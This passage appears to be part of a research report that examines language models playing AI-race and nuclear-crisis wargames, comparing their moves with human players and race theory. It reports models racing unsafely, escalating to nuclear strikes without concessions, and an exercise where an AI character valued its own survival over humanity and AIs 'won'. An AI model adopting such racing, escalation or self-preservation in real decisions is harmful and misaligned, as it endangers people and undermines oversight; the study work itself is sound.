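Published writing can also enter a game through its design. *AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation* (Ghiberdic and Zoe L, 2026) describes a game in which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek compete in yearly turns. Each company's own language model plays that company, so Claude plays Anthropic and GPT plays OpenAI. The players send each other short messages and choose up to two actions a turn from a menu of seven, including buying computing power, lobbying their government and reducing a rival's influence. The United States and China also have resources and values, but no model plays them.

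The designers based the structure loosely on Payne's nuclear-crisis games. They did not build directly on the formal race models, though they consider the ideas similar. They took the companies' starting resources from published estimates. They prompted a language model for starting scores from 0 to 100 for risk tolerance, openness, time horizon and democratic tendency, then adjusted some by hand. The language model's output therefore helped determine how reckless or secretive each actor was at the start of the game, presumably based on what people have written about that actor.

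The rules add further assumptions. A company's score combines an "alignment" score from the judges with a formula in which computing power, capital and influence each count for about a third, so buying computing power brings a company closer to winning. Each company's values also stay close to those of its home country. None of the seven actions is safety research, an agreement to slow down or a commitment that others can check, although the designers list the last two as future additions. A player can hold back only by choosing other actions. If the companies race, it is hard to tell whether the players, the scoring or the available actions caused this.

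Three juries, each made up of Claude, GPT and Gemini, check proposed actions, score the companies and the state of the world, and update the two countries' values each year. All the models playing the game except DeepSeek are therefore also jurors. Claude consistently improved most from its starting position. It may have played best, or the juries may have favored the kind of play Claude tends to produce. In Snow Globe, an umpire trained on the same texts as the players could affect the outcomes, and here the juries can also affect the scores.

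Ghiberdic and Zoe L report several patterns from dozens of three-year runs, and most of them follow closely from the design. When an event partly nationalised American computing power and put Chinese laboratories under state oversight, players consolidated their resources. When an event announced a breakthrough in alignment research, players became more open, but the event's description already included a shift in norms of cooperation. Players bought more resources when the formula had more weight, and showed more restraint when the alignment score had more weight. This shows that the players respond to incentives.

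The message channel is a clearer case of circularity. The designers included it partly because an earlier study of language models had found that a simple channel raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. Runs that used the channel had higher prosperity scores, but the earlier finding had shaped the rules, and the players and judges may have read it. The designers also noticed similarities between their game and Intelligence Rising, including concentrated power, unstable races and blocs along national lines. But their game ties companies to their countries and makes computing power central, and the models may have read what the facilitators of Intelligence Rising published. The similarities are therefore weak evidence that real companies behave this way.

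The only real surprise was that DeepSeek kept raising its own openness and democratic tendency, apparently against its starting values. This is probably not strong evidence that it was doing more than repeating what has been written about AI races, although unexpected moves, such as refusing to race, can be. The juries reward such behaviour, post-training may encourage it, and the game's designers suspect that their setup favours alignment. They present the game as a proof of concept for finding possibilities, and ask for longer games and more runs before anyone draws conclusions. More runs would make the patterns clearer but would not remove the assumptions that produced them.

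### Published games as training text

Developers can collect this game's public code and its description, which a language model helped to draft, as training data for future models. If they do, a later model may learn how Claude played Anthropic in 2026 and play Anthropic the same way. Other games already build on earlier games and scenarios. Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals wargame* was adapted from an exercise designed by the *AI 2027* team. Contrary Research's game for a retreat placed five human teams in a world inspired by *AI 2027* and had an AI game master decide what happened after each round. The game master may know the scenario well, in which case human players who try something outside the story need a model familiar with the story to accept it.

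*Performative Prediction* (2023) traces a related idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative published forecast would change the economic activity it was meant to predict. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and traffic gets heavier. Writing about AI races could affect governments in a similar way. It might make them hurry, which would make the writing more accurate, or frighten them into a treaty. Either response would be a change in the world, but if the writing changes only the simulated players, the game matches the theory better without any such change.

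The earlier numbers show why this loop is misleading. Suppose that after a few years of published games, the chance of an echo rises from 0.8 to 0.9. If the race model is wrong, simulated players will agree with it 92% of the time instead of 84%. But the likelihood ratio for one race will fall from 1.14 to 1.07. A researcher who followed the rate of agreement would see the model doing better each year, even as each race provided weaker evidence for it.

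Real leaders might also read the writing about AI races and follow it, in which case a language model that repeats it would match their behavior. That possibility is a reason to consider the race model more likely before running any games, and one could look for evidence of it in what officials read and say. The simulated race is not evidence that leaders follow the writing, because a player that repeats it would race even if no official had read any of it.

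### Human players have read the stories too

Barrie and Törnberg note that economics students are more likely than others to reach equilibrium outcomes in coordination games, and call this a human form of data leakage. They cite the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who thought that social science always faces this problem because its concepts become part of the life it describes. If having read about AI races spoils the evidence from language-model players, perhaps it also spoils the evidence from wargames with human players.

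The facilitators of Intelligence Rising describe their players in some detail. At least 39 of their 43 games included participants who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players already worked in these fields, and in another 15, more than half were training for them. All five conference games were at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common. The facilitators found most of the other groups by word of mouth. Many of these players must have known the arguments about AI races before they played.

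Each team also has formal victory conditions, and the designers set up the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. They made AI progress faster than their own median forecasts to surprise the players. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three facilitators helped design the game, judged players' free-form actions and wrote the paper, and that this pushes the stories in particular directions. They also report that the facilitators regularly exchanged lessons, so their impressions are not independent, and that the facilitators filled in written records for only 17 of the games.

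In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay because of safety concerns. No team took it. Many players cared about AI safety, so their own opinions don't easily explain this. They may have felt real competitive pressure, or they may have wanted to win a game that was about to end. They may also have been repeating what they had read about how companies behave. The result fits the race models, but players with the same reading and the same victory conditions might well have done the same even if the models were wrong about real companies.

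Players portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, and the companies as less responsible than either government. This suggests the players weren't all following the familiar script about a reckless rival. But most of them came from Europe and North America, so their portrayal is weak evidence about China. The facilitators noticed that these players were more comfortable playing Western actors, and doubted that confidence made a portrayal accurate. Even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

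The AI Futures Project's exercises depend on a published scenario even more directly. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, describes an exercise with about a dozen people in which AI advanced at the pace forecast in *AI 2027* and a member of that team was the facilitator. Adler played the AI system, and dice determined that his character would value its own survival over the good of humanity. Such an exercise can't test whether AI will advance that quickly, since every participant has to accept that it does. It can show what informed people do once they accept it. Their choices also change when the premises change. In one version, an unusually competent and worried American government led a pause, and the humans won easily. In another, China was the competent and worried one while the others behaved more or less as expected,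 and the AIs won easily.

People can also echo what has been written about AI races, and the rules make their games circular too, but they differ from language models in two ways. First, people differ more from one another. Suppose each of ten people has an 80% chance of echoing, independently of the others, and all ten race. The odds on the race model rise by a factor of 3.8, compared with 1.03 for ten runs of one language model. At a 50% chance of echoing, the factors are 58 and 1.1. Ten people from one AI safety course would fall between ten independent people and ten runs of one model, because they share a reading list and a facilitator. But even they have had different jobs and read different things, and in the Safe/Unsafe race game people's choices varied more than the models' did.

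The second difference is private knowledge. Adler's group drew on its members' experience in AI and national security, and Sentient Futures gave participants roles that matched their expertise, from government and AI laboratories to farming companies and the media. Someone who has sat in a meeting where a company decided whether to delay a product knows things that never reached the web. Horton and colleagues give the small example of a co-author's parent who runs a construction company and has learned to read upside down, because people in negotiations often write the price they would settle for on the paper in front of them. Now that this trick is in a paper, a language model can learn it, but most such knowledge stays with the people who have it.

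Private knowledge makes a player's choices depend more on what real actors do, which raises the value of a race above the 4 assumed earlier. That knowledge only helps in roles the player knows. A former official playing her old department has it, but a British student playing the Chinese government relies mostly on what he has read, much as a language model does. Much the same objection therefore applies to wargames staffed by such students as to simulated ones.

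Researchers can also find out what human players have read, or choose players who haven't read the literature. Schneider's comparison of NATO and South American officers came close to this. Removing a body of writing from a language model's training means training the model again, as Tice and colleagues did with models far smaller than those that play in race games.

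## One AI race game played by people and by language models

People and language models have played the Safe/Unsafe race game under the same rules, and a formal model predicts how play should go, so the game allows an unusually direct comparison. Fernández Domingos and Han published the results for people in July 2026. Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, published the results for language models a month later.

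### The rules

Two players each run a company. In every round, each picks Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. Safe moves a company one step forward and Unsafe moves it one and a half. Each company also earns points that depend on both choices:

| Your choice | Your points if the rival plays Safe | Your points if the rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

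In each round, the two companies divide 4 points in proportion to their speed, and a Safe company then pays 1 point for its precautions. If both play Safe, each gets 2 and keeps 1. If only one plays Safe, the Safe company gets 1.6 and keeps 0.6, while the Unsafe company gets 2.4. Playing Unsafe therefore earns a company more in any single round, whatever its rival does.

The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a 20% chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Players can't know during a round that it is the last. The company that has gone furthest wins 100 points. If the two companies are tied, each gets 50.

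Only a company that wins or ties can suffer a setback, which comes at the end of the race and wipes out everything the company has earned. The probability of a setback is a cap multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company played Unsafe. The cap is 10%, 60% or 90% and stays the same throughout a race. Under the 60% cap, a winner that played Unsafe in three of nine rounds has a 20% chance of a setback.

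Two features of this rule affect what we can learn about AI from the game. First, a setback hurts only the company that suffers it, whereas in the 2013 model by Armstrong and his co-authors a disaster ruins the outcome for everyone. Second, a company that finishes behind keeps its earnings no matter how reckless it was, so a player can sometimes gain by losing on purpose.

### A nine-round race

Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and each player sticks to one choice. If both play Safe, each earns 9 points from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize, for a total of 59. If both play Unsafe, each has 18 + 50 = 68 points before the risk of a setback. Under the 10% cap, each has a 0.9 probability of keeping those points, so the expected score is 61.2. If only one plays Unsafe, that player wins the whole prize and has 100 + 9 × 2.4 = 121.6 points before the risk of a setback, while the Safe player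 ends with 5.4.

| Expected points over nine rounds | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player, both Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Each player, both Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| A lone Unsafe player | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| A lone Safe player | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Under the 10% cap, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. Under the 60% cap, the best choice is to match the rival. Against a Safe rival, a company earns 59 points by playing Safe and 48.6 by playing Unsafe. Against an Unsafe rival, it earns 5.4 by playing Safe and 27.2 by playing Unsafe. Both companies earn the most when both play Safe, but neither wants to be the only one playing Safe. The 90% cap has the same structure, though against an Unsafe rival, playing Unsafe earns only 1.4 points more than playing Safe.

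Players can also switch between Safe and Unsafe during the race. Suppose your rival always plays Safe. If you play Unsafe in the first round and Safe afterwards, you finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize, for a total of 110.4 points. Because only one of your nine rounds was Unsafe, your chance of a setback is 10% even under the 90% cap, and you expect 99.4 points instead of 59. A player that always plays Safe is therefore easy to exploit at every cap.

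Suppose your rival always plays Unsafe. If you play Safe first and Unsafe after that, you stay half a step behind for the rest of the race. You earn 0.6 + 8 × 2 = 16.6 points and keep them all, because only winners risk the setback. Playing Unsafe from the start brings 27.2 points under the 60% cap but only 6.8 under the 90% cap, so losing is the better choice there.

A player who worked this out would therefore play differently under different caps.

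### The theory and its predicted switch

The game derives from a race model that Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built with evolutionary game theory in *To regulate or not*. In this kind of theory, players with fixed habits, rather than perfectly rational companies, make up a large population. They meet in pairs and tend to copy the habits of those who earn more. The habits that end up most common are the theory's prediction. Han, who led this work, is also an author of both later papers.

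In the 2019 model, some developers always play Safe and some always play Unsafe. Others, called conditionally safe, start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move. The race runs to a fixed number of steps, so an Unsafe developer finishes sooner. When the prize is near and large, the points earned along the way hardly matter, and the model's prediction depends on the speed of Unsafe development (1.5) and the chance p that a developer who always plays Unsafe suffers a setback.

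Two developers who both play Safe split the prize equally, as do two who both play Unsafe. The Unsafe pair reach the prize 1.5 times as fast, but each keeps their half only with probability 1 − p. Their expected payoff per round is therefore 1.5 × (1 − p) times that of the Safe pair, so both developers are better off playing Safe when p is above about 33%.

But the population won't necessarily become safe. A developer equally likely to meet a Safe or an Unsafe rival expects a quarter of the prize from playing Safe, since it gets half against a Safe rival and nothing against an Unsafe one. Playing Unsafe brings the whole prize against a Safe rival and half against an Unsafe one, an average of three quarters, which is then multiplied by 1.5 × (1 − p). Safe has the higher expected return only when p is above 78%. When p is between 33% and 78%, all the developers would gain if everyone played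 Safe, but the population still drifts towards Unsafe. Han and colleagues recommend regulation in this range and warn that it could do harm when p is below 33%.

The model therefore predicts nearly universal Unsafe play at a risk of 60% and mostly Safe play at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han began their experiment with these two risk caps.

The evolutionary model published with the experiment adds a fourth habit, starting with Unsafe and then copying the rival. In a population of 100 where players strongly prefer to copy high earners, the most common habit at the 10% cap is always playing Unsafe. At the 60% cap it is starting Unsafe and copying, and at the 90% cap it is starting Safe and copying. Two players who start Unsafe and copy each other never stop playing Unsafe, so the predicted *Unsafe rate*, the share of decisions in which a player picks Unsafe, hardly changes between the 10% cap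 (99.2%) and the 60% cap (98.0%). At the 90% cap it is 1.9%.

This prediction helps detect whether models only repeat what has been written about AI races, since few people would guess it without knowing the theory. People would expect players to become more careful as the risk rises, but not to ignore a rise from 10% to 60% and then almost completely stop racing.

### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and 340 finished. Participants had five attempts to pass a test on the rules before playing, and 27 failed. The 100-point prize was worth £2, on top of £2 for taking part.

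The researchers *preregistered* two main predictions, meaning that they published them before collecting the data. The first was that people would play Safe more often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap. They did not, as the Unsafe rate from the second round on was 55.8% under the 60% cap and 56.4% under the 90% cap.

The second prediction was that people who like risk would play Unsafe more often. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70 points. The choice did not predict how people played.

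When the first results differed from the theory, the researchers added a third group with a 10% cap. Its Unsafe rate was 64.0%, about 8 points higher than in the other two groups. The difference is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant in the researchers' main model, which controls for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk, whether or not the model also includes earlier moves in the race. The 10% group also played months later and was 69% South African, against 23% in the 60% group. People may respond a little to the level of risk, but the theory predicted a 97-point fall in the Unsafe rate.

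The researchers then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that people responded to their rivals. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so. People who opened with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later, though this link is weaker.

The paper's title emphasizes falling behind, but the evidence for that finding is much weaker. In one version of the analysis, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but only in rounds after both players had chosen Safe. This effect is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's opening move. After rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with players who were further ahead choosing Unsafe slightly more often. When the researchers estimated a single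 effect of position for all situations, it was close to zero and slightly positive.

Fernández Domingos and Han call these analyses exploratory and say they do not show causes, because each choice depends on everything that has happened in the race so far. The measured factors also explain only a small part of the variation between decisions. We can fairly conclude from the experiment that people often copied a rival's recklessness and paid much less attention to their own risk than they should have according to the theory.

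The evolutionary model predicts Unsafe rates much closer to the human ones if its players copy high earners only weakly and often change habits at random, which keeps the population mixed. However, the researchers chose the model's habits after seeing the data. They included copying because people copied, and an Unsafe start because many people started that way. They also tuned the strength of copying to fit. As with the enmity setting in the last section, a fit obtained this way gives the model little support, and the untuned version got the 90% group badly wrong.

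After the game, participants said how familiar they were with game theory and with the game they had just played. Their answers could help show whether people who know the theory play differently, a question similar to whether language models repeat what has been written about AI races.

### Can the model follow the race?

Every participant in the human experiment had passed a test on the rules. Pham and colleagues wanted a similar check before interpreting a language model's behavior, so they asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, 41 questions about the game. With several wordings and repeats, this gave 685 answers.

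| Type of question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looking up the points for one round | 100.0% |
| Recalling a rule | 97.4% |
| Scoring the end of a race | 53.3% |
| Working out the current state from the record | 37.0% |
| Updating the state after a round | 22.2% |
| Calculating expected points | 16.7% |

The model could recall that Unsafe moves a company one and a half steps, but it usually got the new positions wrong after a round. It could hardly ever do the kind of sum in the nine-round example, which a player needs to choose sensibly. When the researchers gave it a calculator's results, its overall accuracy rose from 52.1% to 75.6%. Rewording changed whether the model answered correctly on 3 of the 41 questions, and none of those three was about recalling rules.

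This result matters for any simulated race because a player can explain the rules fluently and always choose a permitted move without knowing who is winning. Its moves must then be based on something other than the position, and the wording of the prompt is an obvious candidate.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether help with the arithmetic changes behaviour. In 30 races, players saw a card that listed the points, progress and risk each choice would bring in the current round, and in 30 matching races they did not. The Unsafe rate was 60.8% with the card and 52.0% without it, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Only 3.3% of opening moves differed, so most of the gap built up later, as the results of earlier moves entered the record. Players did not earn more with the card, averaging 42.2 points with it and 42.8 without.

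The audit's main weakness is that it covered only one small model, which was not among those the team later compared with people. Larger models may well keep better track of the race, but the paper does not show this.

### Seven models and 340 people

Pham and colleagues compared the records of 340 people with 60 player records from each of seven models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models had no persona prompt, meaning no instruction to take on a character, role, trait or belief.

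Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the figure for people. The three Gemini models from Google chose it most often, between 73% and 83% of the time.

Averages across all three caps can't show whether anyone follows the theory's switch. For five of the models, the paper also gives Unsafe rates at each cap:

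| Player | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap | Change from 10% to 90%, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model, strong copying | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% | −97.3 |
| People, from the second round | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% | −7.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% | −46.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% | −30.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% | −21.2 |
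| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% | −1.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% | +2.2 |

The Gemini models gradually became more careful as the risk rose, but they still chose Unsafe more than half the time at 90%. The two OpenAI models hardly responded to the cap. Each figure comes from only ten races, so differences of a few points are not meaningful, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap between any of these rows and the first.

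Claude Opus 5 comes closest to being an exception. Pham and colleagues report that it played Unsafe in nearly every decision at the 10% cap and in almost none at 90%. Its overall Unsafe rate of 33% suggests that it was already playing Safe at 60%, where the evolutionary model predicts that almost everyone races. If so, Opus 5 switched at a lower cap than the theory predicts, and its choices would fit the simpler fact that two Safe players earn more than two Unsafe ones once the cap is above about 13%. However, when the researchers sorted the races into groups, all of Opus 5's races fell into groups that begin with both players choosing Safe, which does not fit near-constant Unsafe play at the 10% cap.

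Sorting the players by their early moves shows how much people differ from one another. The researchers described each player's first five rounds by the player's own moves, the rival's moves and the gap between them. A program then grouped similar records into dense clusters, without preset categories. It found eleven patterns and left out 13% of the records as too unusual. People showed all eleven patterns, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three patterns of mostly Safe play, and almost all of the two Claude models' records fell into two.

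Part of this is an artefact of the method. People supplied 340 of the 760 records, which gave them more chances to appear in every pattern and a large influence on which patterns the program found. But a second analysis supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict which of eight populations (people and the seven models) had produced a record. It correctly labelled 97% of the records from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but only 33% of the human ones. It labelled the other human records as coming from various models, because some people play like GPT-5-nano and others play like Gemini.

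A model can match people's average without playing like them. GPT-5.4-nano's Unsafe rate was within 2 points of the human one, and its rates at the three caps also look fairly similar to people's. But 52% of its records fitted none of the eleven patterns, and the researchers could barely predict its choices from the state of the race. For people, the rival's last move was by far the best predictor of those tested. It was also the best predictor for Claude Sonnet 5, even though that model played Unsafe less than half as often as people did. A researcher studying how players respond to each other would therefore choose Claude Sonnet 5 as a stand-in for people, although GPT-5.4-nano's average is closer.

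### The same race in other stories

If published stories about AI races drive a simulated player's moves, changing the story should change the moves. Pham and colleagues tested this with what this report calls a disguised game, which keeps the rules and payoffs but uses another story or neutral labels. They wrote eight versions of the race, one about technology, and replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. The player was again Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the randomness in its output switched off.

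In the technology story, the model never chose Unsafe at any cap. In the other stories its Unsafe rate ranged from 0% to about 33%. Over whole races, the largest difference between a story and the abstract version used as a baseline was 34 points.

In every matched pair of races, the model made the same first move whatever the story, and differences appeared only once there was a record of earlier rounds. To separate the story's direct influence from the build-up of small differences, the researchers took saved positions from earlier races and asked the model for a single move in each, changing only the story. The largest difference was 16.7 points. So the story changed how the model continued from the same position, and playing out the race roughly doubled the effect, although the two figures measure different things and we shouldn't compare them too closely.

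This model cut no corners in the technology story, although writing about technology races is full of companies that do. The behavior looks like a narrative prior, but not the one most people would expect. The model may have learned caution in post-training and applied it to a subject that developers associate with safety.

The story may also have had little effect on play, because the letters that stood for the moves mattered at least as much. Six of the stories produced different play from the abstract version when P stood for Safe, but none did when Q stood for Safe. A player that followed the story would have changed its moves under both codes. The effect may therefore come from an interaction between the story and the model's preference for one letter over the other.

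The researchers gave one letter code to odd-numbered runs and the other to even-numbered runs, so any other difference between those runs could look like an effect of the letters. They should have played every run under both codes. More seriously, the model failed the comprehension test for these versions, updating the state correctly 12.5% of the time and scoring the end of the race correctly 17.2% of the time. Pham and colleagues conclude that the result shows how the prompt affected the output, not a player making informed choices in the race.

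The results still show a problem with testing a model on only one story. The payoffs never changed, but a researcher who used one story would have reported that this model never races, and a researcher who used another would have reported that it races a third of the time. Neither would have had any sign that the result depended on the story.

### Persona prompts and measured attitudes to risk

The persona prompts had a far larger effect than the stories. Pham and colleagues adapted the six gambles in the human experiment into six descriptions of a company's executive, from very cautious to very fond of risk. They tested all six descriptions on seven models, five from the main comparison and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family.

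Every model's Unsafe rate was higher under the boldest description than under the most cautious one. The increase ranged from 50.5 points for GPT-5-nano to 98.3 points for GPT-5.6 Terra, and was 81.6 points for Claude Opus 5. Terra had the lowest Unsafe rate of any model under the most cautious description and was within 1.3 points of the highest under the boldest.

Among people, the gamble a participant chose on the same scale did not predict that participant's Unsafe rate. The correlation between the two was −0.015, and the average rate stayed between 49% and 62% for every group on the scale. Giving models the whole range of human attitudes to risk, in the hope of reproducing the variety of human players, would therefore produce a variety that people don't show, at least in this game.

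The gamble and the persona prompt are not equivalent, as Pham and colleagues acknowledge. The gamble measures a person's attitude to risk before the race starts, while the persona prompt is present throughout the race and is in effect an instruction on how to play. If researchers had instructed people to act as a reckless executive, many would probably have played Unsafe more often as well. The result therefore shows that the models followed their instructions, much as the hawks and doves did in Snow Globe, and not that models have strong attitudes to risk and people have weak ones.

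A designer who describes one company's leader as bold and the other's as careful may therefore determine the result before the first move. The result would then repeat the designer's opinion of the leaders, even if the model had never read anything about AI races.

### More than two companies

The persona prompts also affected the one pattern that might otherwise have carried over from people to models, that players become more reckless when they fall behind. Pham and colleagues extended the game to three, four and five companies, all played by copies of OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. Without a persona, the model chose Unsafe in 19.7% of decisions when it was leading and 33.1% when it was last. With the two boldest personas, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63.2%) than when last (50.2%).

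The reversal is probably weak evidence of how the model responds to race pressure, because a player that keeps choosing Unsafe advances faster and so ends up in the lead. In a group of bold players, the leaders are mostly those who were already the most reckless. The same problem affects the human finding about falling behind, since nobody assigned positions at random there either.

GPT-5.4-nano's position in the race made almost no difference to how often it played Unsafe. Without a persona, it played Unsafe between 83% and 87% of the time whether it was first, last or in the middle. The rate was close to zero with the two most cautious persona descriptions and over 99% with the two boldest.

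In the 2013 model by Armstrong and his co-authors, more teams meant more risk. Here the number of companies had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano's Unsafe rate was 16.2% with three companies, 26.8% with four and 21.9% with five, and GPT-5.4-nano's was 83.7%, 87.0% and 84.0%. But this doesn't cleanly test the prediction, because adding companies also changes the points. The 4 points in each round are split among more companies, so if all five play Safe, each gets 0.8 and spends 1 on precautions, for a net loss of 0.2 a round. There were only ten races for each combination of model, cap and number of companies, and no matching races with two companies.

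### Signs of an echo

The results for this game rule out the simplest kind of repetition, in which every model races because stories about AI races are about racing. The models have presumably read much of the same text, yet their Unsafe rates ranged from 17% to 83%, and the two Claude models and GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe far less often than people did. Such large differences between developers suggest that post-training matters a lot, as it did in Affonso's games. They also mean that a researcher who tests a race model on a single language model could get almost any result, depending on which one they choose.

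A language model could instead repeat the theory. The evolutionary model with four habits appeared in July 2026, too late to be in the training text of the language models that Pham and colleagues tested. But the 2019 model has been public for years, uses the same points and speeds, and also predicts that players will race at a risk of 60% and stop at 90%. None of the five language models with figures for each cap did this. Their play is fairly good evidence that they were not reciting the theory, but only weak evidence against the theory itself, which is about companies.

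It is weaker evidence that they hadn't learned the theory, because applying the theory to a new game takes the skills that the small audited model lacked. A player that has read that companies race when the risk is moderate may be unable to tell whether this race is such a case if it can't work out expected points. The nine-round game also differs from the 2019 model, which has a prize of 10,000 points and a fixed finishing line, so a player that remembered the 78% threshold might rightly see that it does not apply exactly.

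The models responded to changes in wording. Persona prompts moved seven models by 50 to 98 points, and changes of story and code moved the small model by up to 34. The cap on risk, which is the change that matters in the theory, moved people and the two OpenAI models very little and the Gemini models by 21 to 46 points. None of the models with published figures at each cap changed in the way the theory predicts. The Gemini models' gradual decline can be explained without a theory of races, because any player that avoids danger would become more careful on reading that the risk was 90%.

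The human results are therefore more informative about the race model than the language-model results, and they went against its prediction. If Pham and colleagues had found the predicted switch in language models and there had been no human experiment, the race model would have seemed confirmed, but it would have been hard to tell whether the language models had worked out the switch or repeated it from their training data.

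Pham and colleagues describe their work as exploratory, with small pilot runs and no study plan fixed in advance, and they limit each finding to the particular models, prompts and settings they used. The game leaves out harm to others, regulation, talks between companies and uncertainty about what rivals can do. The biggest gap for the question of whether models only repeat what has been written about AI races is that the seven models in the main comparison never played the disguised versions. So far, the direct evidence that the story changes how a model plays this race comes from one small model that couldn't keep track of who was ahead. Better evidence would require testing the seven models on the disguised versions, with every run played under both codes and a comprehension test that the players pass.

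## Competing explanations for escalation in simulated crises

The debate over whether language-model players repeat their training data is most developed for games about military crises. In these games, models have built up their forces, threatened their rivals and sometimes used nuclear weapons. Some researchers attribute this escalation to the strategy literature in the training data, while others attribute it to post-training, the rules of the games or the wording of the prompts. The answer matters for AI race games because they involve a similar rivalry.

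### A guess about the literature

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), copies of one language model play eight imaginary nations over 14 simulated days. Each day a nation can send any number of messages and take up to three other actions from a menu of 27, which runs from trade agreements to a full nuclear attack. A separate model then summarises what happened. The nations are named after colours, but they are easy to recognise. Red regards Pink as a renegade province and Blue supports Pink's security, so a model trained on text about China, Taiwan and the United States will have expectations about all three.

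The researchers gave every action a score, from −2 for de-escalation, such as opening peace talks, to 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. They ran ten games for each of five models and three starting situations. In the neutral situation, which begins without any attack, the models differed widely:

| Model | Average escalation score | Violent, non-nuclear actions | Nuclear strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
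| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.03% | 0% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 5.7% | 7.1% |

Military capacity rose for every model in every situation, although the players could have disarmed. Rivera and colleagues call this an arms-race dynamic and speculate that the models equate military spending and deterrence with security. The rules also contribute, because a nation's military capacity goes up when it joins an alliance as well as when it buys weapons. In one GPT-4 game, White gained a point of military capacity on a day when it made a defence agreement and gained an ally but did not build up its forces. The menu also included a warning that disarming might weaken deterrence, so a player could worry about that without knowing the literature on deterrence.

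People in similar wargames tend to be more cautious than language models. Rivera and colleagues suggested that research on international relations mostly analyses how nations escalate, and that models may have picked up a bias towards escalation from it. They offered this as a hypothesis for future experiments and did not test it.

Their data do allow a rough check, because GPT-4-Base has not gone through post-training and so should show most directly what a model learns from its training text. Nuclear strikes made up 7% of its actions, whereas GPT-4 launched none in 30 games. However, two of the 27 available actions are nuclear strikes, so a player that picked at random would also choose one about 7% of the time. The reasons GPT-4-Base gave suggest that it often wasn't playing the game. One was "blahblah blahblah blah", and another was the opening text of *Star Wars*, which the model was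 repeating but which isn't writing about strategy. The comparison is fair evidence that post-training made GPT-4 more restrained, but poor evidence that the base model had learned aggression from books on strategy. Post-training doesn't always bring restraint, since GPT-3.5 had gone through it and still had the highest average escalation score.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne used newer models and found far more nuclear use. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

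Each turn has three steps. The player first assesses the situation, its rival's credibility and its own judgement. It then forecasts the rival's next move. Finally, it announces an intended action and chooses its actual one, which can be different. Both sides choose at the same time from 30 options, which run from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's capital and cities. Players see only descriptions of the options, but the software gives each one a hidden value. The side whose option has the higher value gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins the game.

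At least one player used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and strategic nuclear threats, such as threats against cities, occurred in 76%. The one game without nuclear use was between two copies of GPT-5.2, which played the full 40 turns without going beyond talk of nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme move, and the game's accident rule, which occasionally replaces a nuclear-level move with a stronger one, turned it into all-out war. The 95% may be slightly too high, because Payne counts every move at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike as nuclear use, and two of the higher moves are only threats.

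Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and the players picked none of them in about 650 choices. The mildest move they made, returning to the positions before the crisis, accounted for 6.9% of choices. In *Shall we play a game?*, a summary for general readers, Payne (2026) adds that the players expressed little horror at the prospect of all-out nuclear war, although he had reminded them of its consequences.

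Payne considers several reasons why the nuclear taboo had so little force, without settling on one. The models lack fear, they may simply have been calculating, and the Cold War literature often treats battlefield nuclear weapons as usable. He suggests that the models made no concessions either because training taught them to escalate but not to give in, or because they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

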